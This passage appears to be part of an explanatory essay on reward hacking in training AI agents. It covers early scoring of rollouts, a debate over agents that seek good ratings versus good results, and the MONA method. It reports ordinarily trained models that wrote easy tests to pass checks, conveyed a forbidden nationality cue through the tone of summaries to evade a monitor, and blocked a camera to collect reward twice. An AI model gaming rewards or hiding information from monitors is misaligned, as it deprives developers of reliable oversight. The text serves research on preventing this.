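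Training can tolerate a lot of disagreement if the errors are unsystematic. *Before the Rollout Ends* proves that when errors in different groups are independent and cancel out on average, their effect on an update shrinks with the square root of the number of groups. With 16 groups per update, as in this experiment, the typical error is a quarter of what it would be with one group. Errors that always push in the same direction don't shrink with more groups, and those are the errors that an agent learns to exploit. Early scores also made more of the groups usable for training. In 43.8% of groups, all eight attempts would have ended with the same result, so a pass or fail would have taught the agent nothing, but the early scores allowed training on most of these groups.

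The researchers looked for two kinds of exploitation and found neither. The trained agent's runs became shorter, but not just because it was submitting its work early. It submitted within 40 steps in 27.1% of runs, compared with 32.7% for training on full runs, and this share didn't rise over time. Claims of success without having run any program were rare under every method (0.4–0.6%). These checks rule out some obvious tricks, including a version of the false "All tests pass". Longer training might still lead to others, as it did for Cheng and colleagues, whose model trained well for more than 200 steps before it learned to say "Thank you".

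Another test in the paper measured how much the scores rise with the length of a run. A judge model scored 500 runs, one for each task, at every tenth step, without seeing any other attempts. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the runs and their final results were the same at every step. The penalty for wrong probabilities (the average negative log-probability of the actual result) rose from 0.755 to 3.514. Always answering 50% would have given a penalty of 0.693.

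This drift would also stop the remedy for delay from working, because rewarding changes in value discourages idle steps only if those steps leave the score unchanged. With these scores, an agent would gain about 0.42 in reward on average just by continuing from step 10 to step 100. *Before the Rollout Ends* therefore advises against using the scores to reward individual steps.

### Wanting a good result or a good evaluation

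Some alignment researchers think the problem is more fundamental than errors in a particular scorer and depends on what the trained agent is trying to do. One agent might aim to get the invoices right, while another might aim to get the highest possible rating from a reviewer. The two behave alike as long as good plans are the easiest way to get good ratings. But the second agent has a reason to look for plans that the reviewer would overrate, and the more capable it is, the more of them it will find. The first agent can also misjudge a plan, but it has no reason to look for plans that it would misjudge.

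On this argument, a better reviewer would not solve the problem, because the developers would still have built an agent that tries to fool it, and the reviewer would have to withstand every plan the agent could think of. They would do better to build an agent that cares about the invoices. They could still use scores in training, since a reward given during training shapes an agent's habits without necessarily making the agent want the reward itself.

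The most important reply is that somebody still has to give the agent the right goal, and can only do so using the same fallible human judgment. If users reward the agent for patches that only look correct, it may learn the goal of producing patches that look correct. It would then pursue that goal fully, even with no reviewer to fool. A fair comparison would weigh the risk of a fooled reviewer against the risk of a badly taught goal, but the original argument examines only the first.

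Critics also say that a reviewer only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find an error worth exploiting. The reviewer could see the agent's reasoning and its finished plan, and could refuse any plan that would make the agent too clever to review. Having the agent consider only two or three plans isn't enough, because something must have selected those plans from all the others, and that selection can go wrong too.

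Defenders answer that small flaws in a goal do less damage than small flaws in a reviewer, because nothing searches for the flaws in the goal. They add that when an agent wants good ratings, there are two gaps, one between what people want and what the reviewer looks for, and another between what the reviewer looks for and what gets a high rating. Critics respond that the size of the gaps matters more than their number.

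Another objection is that every agent chooses plans by some internal sense of which is best, so the worry applies only to an agent that aims to produce that favourable feeling. A hedonist has this aim, but someone who enjoys helping a friend may simply want to help.

I find the distinction useful, but I think the critics are right that it doesn't settle how to train anything. Cheng and colleagues' model ended up saying "Thank you" because training reinforced whatever scored well, whether or not the model wanted a high score. The argument applies more directly to tree search and guided decoding, in which the software looks for the highest-scoring continuation, whatever the language model inside it may want. Such a search is fairly safe because it considers only a few candidates.

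### Rewarding approval instead of results

If an agent learns from the eventual results of its actions, it may discover that an early step can make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove this incentive. Their method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each step only for what it achieves immediately, $r^I$, and for an overseer's opinion of how much it will help later, $r^A$:

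$$\text{ordinary training: } r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $V(s')$ is the expected reward from all later steps. In ordinary training, the agent's foresight comes from the rewards it later receives, whereas under MONA the overseer provides it.

Suppose the invoicing agent first writes tests and then writes a patch, which earns 1 if it passes those tests. A reviewer gives thorough tests 0.8 and easy tests 0.7, since the easy ones are correct as far as they go. The patch passes the thorough tests 60% of the time and the easy ones 95% of the time. Ordinary training adds the two rewards,

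$$0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 \quad \text{for thorough tests,} \qquad 0.7 + 0.95 = 1.65 \quad \text{for easy tests,}$$

so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.7 at the first step, so it learns to write thorough ones. The reviewer never had to notice that easy tests were a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues ran almost this experiment with a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they had told to program badly so that it had room to improve. Another language model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much they covered. Ordinary training produced easy tests, high rewards and code that did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA used the same rewards at each step and led to lower rewards, but the code did better on the good tests.

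In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned it. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, then decided accordingly. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

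The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects the box falling in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. Its approval scores came from the values of a policy that did the task honestly, so each score was an estimate of how well the task would go if a well-behaved agent continued it. When the researchers added noise to these scores, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise it could succeed at some planning distances without blocking the camera.

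Approval must not depend on what actually happens later, which conflicts with the most direct way to estimate a value. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether it was right. The cheating came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy. In the invoicing example, a forecast of whether the patch will pass would give thorough tests 0.6 and easy tests 0.95, so the agent would write easy tests again. Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from finishing the work repeatedly, would have the same defect. If the final reward is faulty, rewarding earlier steps with an accurate forecast of it repeats the fault at every step, so an overseer's opinion can be a better reward even if it predicts the final reward less accurately.

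MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. The coding agent could still write a patch that returns the answers its tests expect. An agent also still benefits from making its current step look good to the overseer, so MONA would not have prevented the false assurances of Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues object to Liang and colleagues' remedy, feedback given in hindsight, because it can encourage tricks that take several steps. They would rather have overseers judge actions before seeing the outcomes, and improve the overseers. Which method is safer probably depends on whether it is easier for the agent to mislead people about a single step or to tamper with the later outcome.

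The drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on expert approval would probably never have learned to play it. In Go, missing such moves would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the final reward is faulty, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be a way to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues thought in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and that developers should first try to monitor for exploitation and correct it. They intend MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer check reliably.
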